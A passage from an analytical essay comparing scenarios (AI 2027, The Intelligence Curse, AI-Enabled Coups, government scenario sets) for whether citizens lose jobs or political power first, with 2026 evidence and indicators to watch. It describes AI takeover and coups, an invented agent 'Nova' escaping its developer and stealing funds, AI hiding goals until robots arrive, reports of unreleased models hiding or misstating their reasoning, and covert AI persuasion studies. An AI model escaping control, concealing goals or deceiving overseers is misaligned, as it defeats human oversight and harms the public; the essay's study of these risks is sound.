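| Drago and Laine, *The Intelligence Curse* | AI does office work more cheaply than people | Economic leverage, starting with would-be junior staff | One to five years once AI beats people at most work | Yes, while voters can still insist on new laws |
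| Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* | AI becomes better value than people in most roles | No fixed order | No dates | Yes at first, but it gets harder |
| Davidson and colleagues, *AI-Enabled Coups* | A few people get AI that can replace soldiers, officials and staff | Military leverage, or political leverage if an elected leader does it | A sudden seizure after months or years of preparation | Probably not |
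| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | AI takes over AI research | Political leverage, above all over AI itself | About a year | Not in the race ending, and only if the rulers fall out in the other |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | Automation spreads under a deal between the US and China | Economic leverage | About eight years | Partly, because voters can still remove the government |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | Organisations adopt AI slowly | Little for a long time | Decades | Yes |

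Nearly all of these writers think that people have leverage because somebody needs them, and that this leverage is easier to protect early. But they mean very different things by "early". For Drago and Laine, it means before companies stop hiring juniors. In *AI 2027*, it means before a committee votes in October 2027, when nearly everyone who wants a job still has one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect voters to have several elections in which to act.

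The accounts differ mainly in whether citizens lose their jobs or their political power first. In *The Intelligence Curse* and Plan A, they lose their jobs first and their political power later, if at all. In *AI 2027* and several of the coup stories, a small group or an AI takes control while most people are still working. If people lose their jobs first, they can see what is happening to them, but each year fewer of them can strike over it. If they lose political power first, a general strike could still stop the country, but hardly anyone knows there is a reason to call one.

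### Six assumptions behind the split

In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research before most other work. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers before it has its other large effects. They doubt the faster scenario, arguing in a footnote that AI improves quickly where developers have a huge dataset for it to imitate, or a digital task that soon shows whether an attempt worked. They add that progress elsewhere is harder to predict. This argument could also count against them, because much of AI research is programming, which meets these conditions well. But AI research also involves choosing which expensive experiments to run and waiting for the results, where AI may not improve as quickly. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of AI research consists of these slow steps. In Plan A, the law determines the order, because governments ban intelligence explosions and let other automation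 go ahead.

The accounts also differ on how far robots lag behind AI that works on a computer. Drago and Laine think explosive growth has to wait for general-purpose robots. The wait would protect lorry drivers and soldiers for a while, but it would also delay a generous basic income, which they think only such growth could fund. In *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month. At that rate, replacing 30 million manual workers one for one would take two and a half years, compared with fifty years at 50,000 a month.

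The number of leading projects depends partly on who automates research first. Drago and Laine expect several leaders because, if progress is gradual, the first company whose AI improves itself doesn't gain an enormous advantage. The same lead matters much more when progress is fast, so two writers could agree that the leading companies are three months apart and still disagree about whether one could dominate.

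Whether AI obeys its owners mostly affects who gains, since citizens could lose their leverage in either case.

Nobody knows how long institutions would survive without citizens' bargaining power behind them. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions change slowly, but they think incentives outweigh this in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that societies' values follow their technology. Almost all farming societies became strict hierarchies, and industrial ones became freer because they needed educated workers and well-off consumers. This is decent evidence about the direction of change, but the changes Morris describes took generations or longer, so they don't show whether a democracy that no longer needed its people would last five years or fifty.

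The remaining assumption is whether income brings control. Without reform, the best outcome Drago and Laine expect is a society like a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without capital have little influence beyond their own circle. Plan A's dividend also gives people income but little control, unlike voting shares or off-switches.

### One country, one change at a time

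A simple invented country shows what each assumption does. It holds elections every four years from year 2. AI can do most office jobs from year 4, and robots that can drive lorries, repair power lines and serve as soldiers arrive in year 9. A law keeps people in charge of AI research. Three companies have AI of similar quality, with the leader three months ahead, and the AI obeys its owners. Courts and elections keep working for four years after people can no longer strike or mutiny, and then fail. People without jobs live on a payment that parliament can cut.

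Let *j* be the year in which AI can do office jobs, *l* the robots' delay, *s* the number of years that institutions last unaided, and *t* the first year in which somebody could seize power. Political leverage then ends in year

min(*j* + *l* + *s*, *t*)

With the starting assumptions nobody can seize power, so it ends in year 4 + 5 + 4 = 13.

| What changes | Office workers lose leverage | Manual workers and soldiers lose leverage | Voters lose leverage |
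|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 4 | Year 9 | Year 13 |
| AI takes over AI research in year 1 | Year 4 | Year 9 | Year 3 |
| Robots arrive without delay | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
| One company supplies all the advanced AI | Year 4 | Year 9 | Year 9 |
| The AI has hidden goals of its own | Year 4 | Year 9 | Year 9 |
| Institutions last 40 years unaided | Year 4 | Year 9 | Year 49 |
| Citizens can switch off half of all machines, including new ones | Year 4 | Year 9 | No fixed date |

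Only early automation of AI research reverses the order. If capability then doubles every month, the top company's three-month lead becomes an eightfold advantage, and under the table's assumptions the head of that company needs two more years to turn this into control of the country. He has no robot soldiers in year 3, so he would have to rule through the systems that officials rely on, like the chief executive in Kastner's story. Until year 9, the human army could remove him if it found out. The robots' delay doesn't prevent this takeover, but it gives people six years to undo it instead of one.

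The delay also affects whether voters can still threaten to strike when an election comes. In the unchanged country, people vote in year 6, when office workers are already losing their jobs but dockers can still close the ports. If robots arrive in year 4, strikes have stopped being a threat two years before that election. Votes still count, so a new government could pass protective laws, but voters would have no other way to put pressure on it.

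If there is only one supplier, voters lose their leverage four years earlier, because whoever controls that supplier can take over as soon as its robots replace the soldiers. Voters also lose their leverage four years earlier if the AI has hidden goals, assuming that it waits to take over until it no longer needs people to do physical work. In that case, ministers and company owners lose their power too.

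Sturdier institutions give the longest extension, but that estimate has the least evidence behind it. No democracy has ever stopped needing its people, so an estimate of four years is about as easy to defend as one of forty. In practice, the changes would also be linked. For example, AI that did its own research in year 1 would probably design better robots well before year 9.

### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

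Two groups have written scenarios specifically to see what happens when assumptions change. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI makes AI research as a whole at least three times faster and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. Treating each as true or false gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team threw out those it found implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. It did not estimate how likely the remaining scenarios were.

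| Scenario | Work | Public resistance | Who holds power in the two endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI mostly helps people who keep their jobs | Protests cannot recall AI that is already all over the internet | Many people and companies, or governments with new powers to fight cybercrime |
| Big AI | In one ending, AI does about 40% of American cognitive work by 2029 | Protests grow, but many demonstrators depend on AI services | Owners of AI companies, or three companies that can block laws |
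| Diplomacy | Unemployment eventually rises where labour protection is weak | An escaped AI frightens people, and governments respond | Licensed companies under a treaty, or the American and Chinese governments |
| Arms Race | Junior programmers lose their jobs first | Demands for openness achieve little | Two governments whose armies are partly automated, or three rival blocs |
| Take-off | AI can do nearly all remote office work by late 2028 | Protests lead to stricter biological safety rules | AI that mostly looks after people, or AI that was hiding its goals |

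One ending, "Silicon Blackmail", doesn't fit the pattern in the invented country. Political power moves to companies even though people still direct AI research and most workers presumably still have jobs. When the European Union tries to strengthen its data protection rules, the three leading AI companies warn that they might leave the European market. Businesses there can no longer manage without them, so the EU gives in. Several American states then try to regulate how AI is used in hiring and lending, and the companies threaten to leave those states as well. Elections and civil liberties continue, but politicians avoid laws that might provoke the companies.

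The companies are doing to governments what strikers do to employers. This suggests that the invented country also needed an assumption about whether governments and employers can manage without a few suppliers. If they can't, a single company might gain a veto over laws soon after year 4, long before it has any robots.

The companies' threat to leave in Özcan and colleagues' story is strongest against a government acting alone. They would lose a huge market by leaving Europe, and they would find it much harder to play American states off against each other if those states agreed on common rules. Citizens also lose less when companies hold a veto than they would in a coup, because a large enough coalition of voters could still build public alternatives or break the companies up.

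Resistance succeeds best in the Diplomacy scenario. In 2027 an AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control and collects about $140,000, mostly through phishing and thefts from cryptocurrency wallets. Within weeks, AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas, and the American president asks companies to pause new releases. In the Take-off scenario, terrorists use AI to release an engineered virus at an airport about two years later, and a few people die. The public is furious, and governments monitor sewage and crack down on biology laboratories, but companies keep adopting AI because those without it can't compete. Nova does less harm than the virus but has more political effect, partly because it escapes while people can still do without the technology. Both events are invented, so they illustrate the case for acting early but aren't evidence for it.

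The team treated public backlash as a cause, because it could make a treaty more likely, but treated job losses mainly as a result of more capable AI. It counted backlash only if more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanted to shut AI progress down completely. The stories still include smaller movements, such as the millions of people who, after the Nova incident, limit their use of AI and support businesses that guarantee human service. *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the project, warns that many people underestimate how strongly society might resist.

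These scenarios are a limited test of the six assumptions, because the nine factors cover automated research, the number of leaders and whether AI shares its developers' goals, but not the robots' delay, the strength of institutions or citizens' control of capital. The team also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would probably not see AI as urgent enough. The project is not fully independent of the accounts it might check, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson were among the experts who gave feedback. It is therefore not surprising that in one ending misaligned AI systems agree on a joint successor, much as they do in *AI 2027*.

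### The British government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers a second comparison, written to help British officials test their policies. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for displacement means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

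| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Adoption | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

AI's capabilities are a poor guide to how quickly workers lose leverage in these scenarios. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and total unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, competition leads companies to accept the legal risks of replacing people. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment reaches recession levels.

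Open competition doesn't protect jobs either. Open Frontier has the highest score for distribution, but many companies there lay off junior staff and some middle managers because good AI is cheap. Having several AI suppliers mainly protects citizens against whoever might control a sole supplier.

Public opposition has its clearest effect in Slow Burn, where populist parties campaign against AI and some organisations decide not to use it. In Transformation Economy, AI is the decisive political issue and there are large protests, but adoption still scores 5. This is little evidence of whether real voters would fail. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out any action by the British government, so the protesters in these scenarios cannot win a new law in Britain.

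In Transformation Economy, power moves abroad. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and much of the profit leaves Britain. The British government collects less tax on wages and has to spend more on welfare. The intelligence curse does not easily fit this case. In its invented budget, workers supplied only 10 of the state's 100 billion crowns once AI companies at home paid the rest. If the AI profits go abroad and company taxes stay at their old 20 billion, the state collects only 30 billion, but workers supply a third of it.

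Such a government would still need its remaining workers, though it would have much less to offer them. Its voters could replace their ministers but not the foreign executives the economy depended on. Most of the main accounts are set in the United States or China, so they contain little about this position, which most of the world's people would be in.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task from 2029. A partnership between the US government and the leading companies controls the best systems, and the public gets AI about six months behind the frontier. Unemployment rises above recession levels while officials approve recommendations they struggle to understand, and the leading AI secretly has goals of its own. Jobs and control disappear at almost the same time. If progress is that fast, the order may hardly matter to voters, since both could be gone before the next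 election.

Robots lag behind AI that does desk work in all five scenarios. Jobs that involve physical work or meeting people are comparatively safe in 2030 even in Take-Off, but the office thinks large-scale automation of physical work could arrive by 2040 in the two most disruptive scenarios. Lorry drivers would then keep their leverage for perhaps a decade after many desk workers had lost theirs.

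### Which assumptions decide the outcome

Whether citizens lose power or jobs first depends mostly on how early AI takes over AI research and whether that leaves one group far ahead, two assumptions that are hard to separate. "Silicon Blackmail" suggests that concentration alone can be enough for citizens to lose power first if nobody can do without the leading companies. Automated research without concentration is less dangerous for citizens, because several rivals with equally good AI can at least expose each other's plots.

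How long the loss lasts depends more on institutions and on citizens' control of capital. Neither set of scenarios varies these two factors systematically, and the accounts mostly assume how they will turn out. Swapping the assumptions about government in Plan A and *The Intelligence Curse* would nearly reverse each forecast, even with the same technology.

The delay in robots' arrival affects who takes power less than it affects how long people have to take it back. The delay would matter far more in a country whose soldiers and dockers were organised and knew what was happening than in one where they found out ten years later.

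Most citizens lose their leverage in much the same way whether or not AI obeys its owners. Its obedience matters a great deal for what happens afterwards, because a human ruler would probably want to keep some people alive, while the AI in *AI 2027*'s race ending does not.

The exact date of AGI hardly affects the order of events, though these writers argue about it a great deal. If every date in the invented country were ten years later, the order would be the same, and voters would have two or three more elections before the first jobs disappeared.

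## Observations that would favour one account over another

Every account expects AI to keep improving, so better AI favours none of them. An observation helps only if one account made it more likely than another did. For two accounts *A* and *B* and an observation *E*, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of *A* against *B* = old odds × P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)

where P(*E* | *A*) is the chance of seeing *E* if *A* is right. If both accounts gave *E* an 80% chance, the odds stay where they were. If one gave it 80% and the other 20%, they shift by a factor of four. Few of these writers put numbers on what they expect, so weighing the evidence of late 2026 means guessing how much it would surprise each of them.

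### Jobs, pay and taxes

Drago and Laine expect large companies to undergo pyramid replacement, which begins with fewer junior hires. Something like it may be under way in the United States. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The white-collar shortfall came mostly from companies hiring fewer people, rather than from layoffs.

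The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. White-collar employment began to fall five months after ChatGPT came out, when people used AI for very little of their work, so AI can hardly have caused the early part of the decline. The size of the shortfall also depends on assuming that office jobs would have kept growing at their old pace.

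Comparing workers with each other gives better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the others. The exposed group was therefore at

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 81%

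of the level it would have reached by keeping pace, which is a gap of 19%. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show nothing comparable. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement*, the three economists add that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Young people have lost ground in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that people learn through practice.

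Iscenko and Millet (2026) disputed an earlier version of these results in January, arguing that AI was not the most plausible cause. The gap has widened since then, long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies. But it shrinks when they account for education, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

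The Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that other studies have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must be contributing to the decline.

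The hiring figures are consistent with every account, so they don't favour any of them. Drago and Laine expect junior workers to suffer first. In *AI 2027*, companies almost stop hiring programmers by mid-2027 while total unemployment barely changes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to supervise AI, which would suit experienced staff. Job losses among experienced workers as well would distinguish between the accounts. Drago and Laine expect those losses to happen in a recession or a bad quarter.

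The labour share is no better as a test, because most of its decline from a twentieth-century level of over 60% came before ChatGPT. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

Drago and Laine treat a shift in the tax mix towards companies as a warning sign, but the mix in the United States has recently moved the other way. According to Congressional Budget Office figures, corporate income taxes supplied about 11% of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year and about 9% in 2025. Taxes on personal incomes and payrolls supplied more than four-fifths, so a general strike would still be ruinous for the government. Because Congress had cut company taxes, the change is poor evidence of what AI companies could pay. It is, however, consistent with the possibility that companies will stop depending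 on workers sooner than governments do, as foreign oil companies once did.

A government that spent more on people as it needed them less would count directly against *The Intelligence Curse*. Irwin and Brown describe one such proposal from Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on the economy. He wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers with several job offers can demand better conditions. He prefers this to cash payments. The jobs would give people more bargaining power than a dividend for as long as the government kept paying for them.

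### What the leading companies have that the public doesn't

The accounts disagree more sharply about how soon AI will speed up its own development.

Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The team examined internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the team includes other companies' models.

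*AI 2027* measures something slightly different, namely how much faster a company finds better algorithms. Suppose algorithms normally account for a fraction *a* of all progress, and everything else continues at its old pace. For overall progress to run *g* times as fast, research on algorithms has to run

*m* = 1 + (*g* − 1) / *a*

times as fast. If *a* is one half, a doubling of overall progress means that *m* is 3, which is what Agent-2 achieves in the story in early 2027. Counting only the part of the speed-up that METR credits to AI gives 2.6. At the two ends of METR's range, *m* would be 1.2 and 4.8.

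The central estimate puts Anthropic roughly on the schedule in *AI 2027*, with a wide margin of error. This finding seems more likely under *AI 2027* than under *AI as Normal Technology*, but perhaps only by a factor of two or three, because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Narayanan also expected fast improvement. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

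Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report from August. According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the private version, the factor was plausibly above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

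The difference is tiny, but it lies at a level Anthropic had chosen to report against. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this in November, and only because Anthropic had given an evaluator access. The delay of about four months is close to what *AI 2027* describes. The reason for the redactions would also be an obstacle to Plan A, which calls for companies to publish exactly the kind of research that rivals could copy.

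*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and researchers said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. The reported gap between public and unreleased models closely matches *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain sells a cheap version of Agent-1 around the start of 2027 and keeps Agent-2 to itself.

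The story is less accurate about secrecy. In it, very few people know about Agent-2, whereas real companies have advertised what their unreleased models can do, most famously with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, so it has to tell investors about risks that OpenBrain can hide. Anton Leicht, who doubted that companies could keep powerful AI to themselves while investors waited, was partly right. People know that stronger models exist, though they know much less about what those models could do in a war or an election.

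Two companies with similar secrets also don't match the comfortable lead that OpenBrain has in AI 2027. They seem to fit better with Steven Veld's sequel, which has three close rivals, and with Drago and Laine, who expect several leaders.

As long as dozens of employees are willing to talk to reporters, as in Mills's account of staff fears, a chief executive would find it hard to hide a coup plot that needed their help. But people at both companies are discussing keeping the strongest models for internal use, which would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. This measure, meant to protect people from misaligned AI, could therefore make a coup easier. Anthropic's spokesperson gave a different objection, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

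OpenBrain's leaders argue against a pause. By contrast, Sam Altman has praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment has said that progress is becoming too fast to keep safe. These statements make Plan A look a little less far-fetched, but they are weak evidence because a company loses nothing by asking for limits that would also bind its competitors.

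### Votes and laws

In September 2026, 1% of Americans named the "advancement of computers/technology" as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which has no separate category for AI. The figure had been 1% or lower every month since March, well below the 4% that *AI 2027* forecast for 2027. By comparison, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' main concerns before the November midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

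People do express concern about AI when pollsters ask about it directly. Bull (2026) reports that 64% of Americans think it is developing too fast (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among workers, 27% worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious.

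General worry about AI is consistent with every account, so it doesn't favour any of them. The Gallup figure is more useful because Plan A depends on AI dominating the 2028 presidential election, and the figure would have to rise from 1% in about two years. A figure this low is consistent with *AI 2027*, which predicts little concern until a leak, and with *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts few effects this early that voters would complain about.

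Local voters were much more active. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures to restrict data centres on ballots in 10 states on 3 November. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. People may vote against a nearby data centre even if they would not tell Gallup that AI is the country's top problem.

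The main accounts discuss the leverage of soldiers, technicians and company staff, but contain little about that of residents, who in many places can refuse a company the site it needs for its machines. The votes are some evidence against the passive public of *AI 2027*, and they support the objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual decline assume uninterrupted technical progress. Their effect on AI itself may be small, because a company that one town rejects can try another or go abroad, and none of these measures affects the chips already running.

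Congress has moved more slowly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law on 4 December:

| Proposal | What it would add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A federal AI regulator | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval comes at release |
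| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast AI improves | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In *AI 2027*, Congress does almost nothing until the leak, so the bills are modest evidence against that account, though members of Congress introduce far more bills than they pass.

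Approval before release would do little about models that companies never meant to release, which are the dangerous ones in *AI 2027* and Kastner's story. Evaluators inside the companies could see these models, but probably not soon. If the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, nine months after the decisive committee vote in *AI 2027* and about six months before the AI Futures Project's median date for full automation of AI research.

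### Persuasion

Several accounts depend on AI being very good at changing people's minds. This happens within months in *AI 2027* and Kastner's story, and over a longer period in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that how persuasive an AI is depends a lot on how it tries to persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without meaning it, while giving money costs them something.

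Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to secret influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the AI argued openly moved it by 21 points.

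This supports the reader who doubted that Kastner's chief executive could gain much by slanting social media. It also casts doubt on how much OpenBrain could achieve with the secret instructions it gives its public AI in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending. The officials who consult Agent-5 for hours a day fall between the two experimental conditions, since they seek out its advice but don't know its aims.

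Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If a fraction *u* of voters use a slanted AI, and it moves *s* percentage points of them from one candidate to the other, the margin between the candidates changes by

2*us*

points. Before the 2026 midterms, 21% of adults told AP-NORC, a polling organisation, that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. If *s* is 1, the margin changes by 0.42 points, which would decide only a very close race. People may also be more attached to a candidate than to their opinion on an economic policy.

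The second study counts less against *Gradual Disempowerment*. A shift of one point every eight weeks would add up to 26 points in four years if the effect kept accumulating. It is unknown whether it would, because people might get used to the slant, notice it, or hear the opposite from someone else's AI.

### How many people an army needs

Evidence that machines had begun to replace soldiers would favour the coup accounts. Some armies have instead been looking for more soldiers. In 2024 Ukraine lowered the age at which it could mobilise men from 27 to 25, in a war where drones were becoming the main cause of casualties. Germany's parliament voted in December 2025 for a new system of military service, meant to help raise the number of soldiers from about 180,000 to 260,000 by 2035. Drones have changed what soldiers do, but armies still need people to launch and repair the drones and to hold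 ground.

The size of armies in 2026 is consistent with every account, because none of them has machines replacing most soldiers by then. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons is better evidence of what governments want. Armies may be less cautious about AI than critics of the coup accounts hope, although a government that wants permission to use such weapons may still be years from relying on them.

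Headcount could also become a misleading measure later, since an army can keep all its soldiers while relying on machines for most of its force. The better measure is how many people have to agree before the machines can act. Davidson thought 10,000 drones might be enough for a coup. A plotter would have to persuade 10,000 pilots if each drone needed its own, but only ten people if each person could command a thousand drones that choose their own targets.

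### What to watch until the end of 2028

The thresholds below are judgement calls, set far enough from the figures of late 2026 that an ordinary fluctuation shouldn't cross them. The one for AI research allows for the story having been too fast. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research runs 25 times faster by July 2027, 27 months after the scenario came out. In a world moving at 70% of that speed, it would take

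27 / 0.7 ≈ 39 months

and happen around the middle of 2028. A speed-up of less than five by the end of that year would be hard to explain as a short delay.

| What to watch | Threshold by December 2028 | Account it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | The gap of 19% falls below 10% while companies use more AI | *The Intelligence Curse* |
| Public spending on people | Taxes on wages lose five points of their share of US federal revenue, and spending on education and training still rises faster than prices | *The Intelligence Curse* |
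| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Their employment falls 10% behind that of people the same age in other jobs | *AI as Normal Technology* |
| Speed of AI research | Evaluators with inside access find that AI makes research on algorithms less than five times faster | *AI 2027* |
| Hidden loyalties | Outside auditors find at least nine in ten of those that researchers deliberately plant in the strongest models | *AI-Enabled Coups* |
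| Voters' response to job losses | Graduate unemployment rises by three points within a year, and Congress passes a law protecting jobs or incomes in the next | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
| Gallup's most important problem | Fewer than 5% name AI or technology in October 2028 | *AI 2040: Plan A*, which needs AI to dominate that election |
| Command of autonomous weapons | A major army lets one person command a thousand weapons that choose their own targets | *AI 2040: Plan A*, which relies partly on human soldiers until about 2040 |
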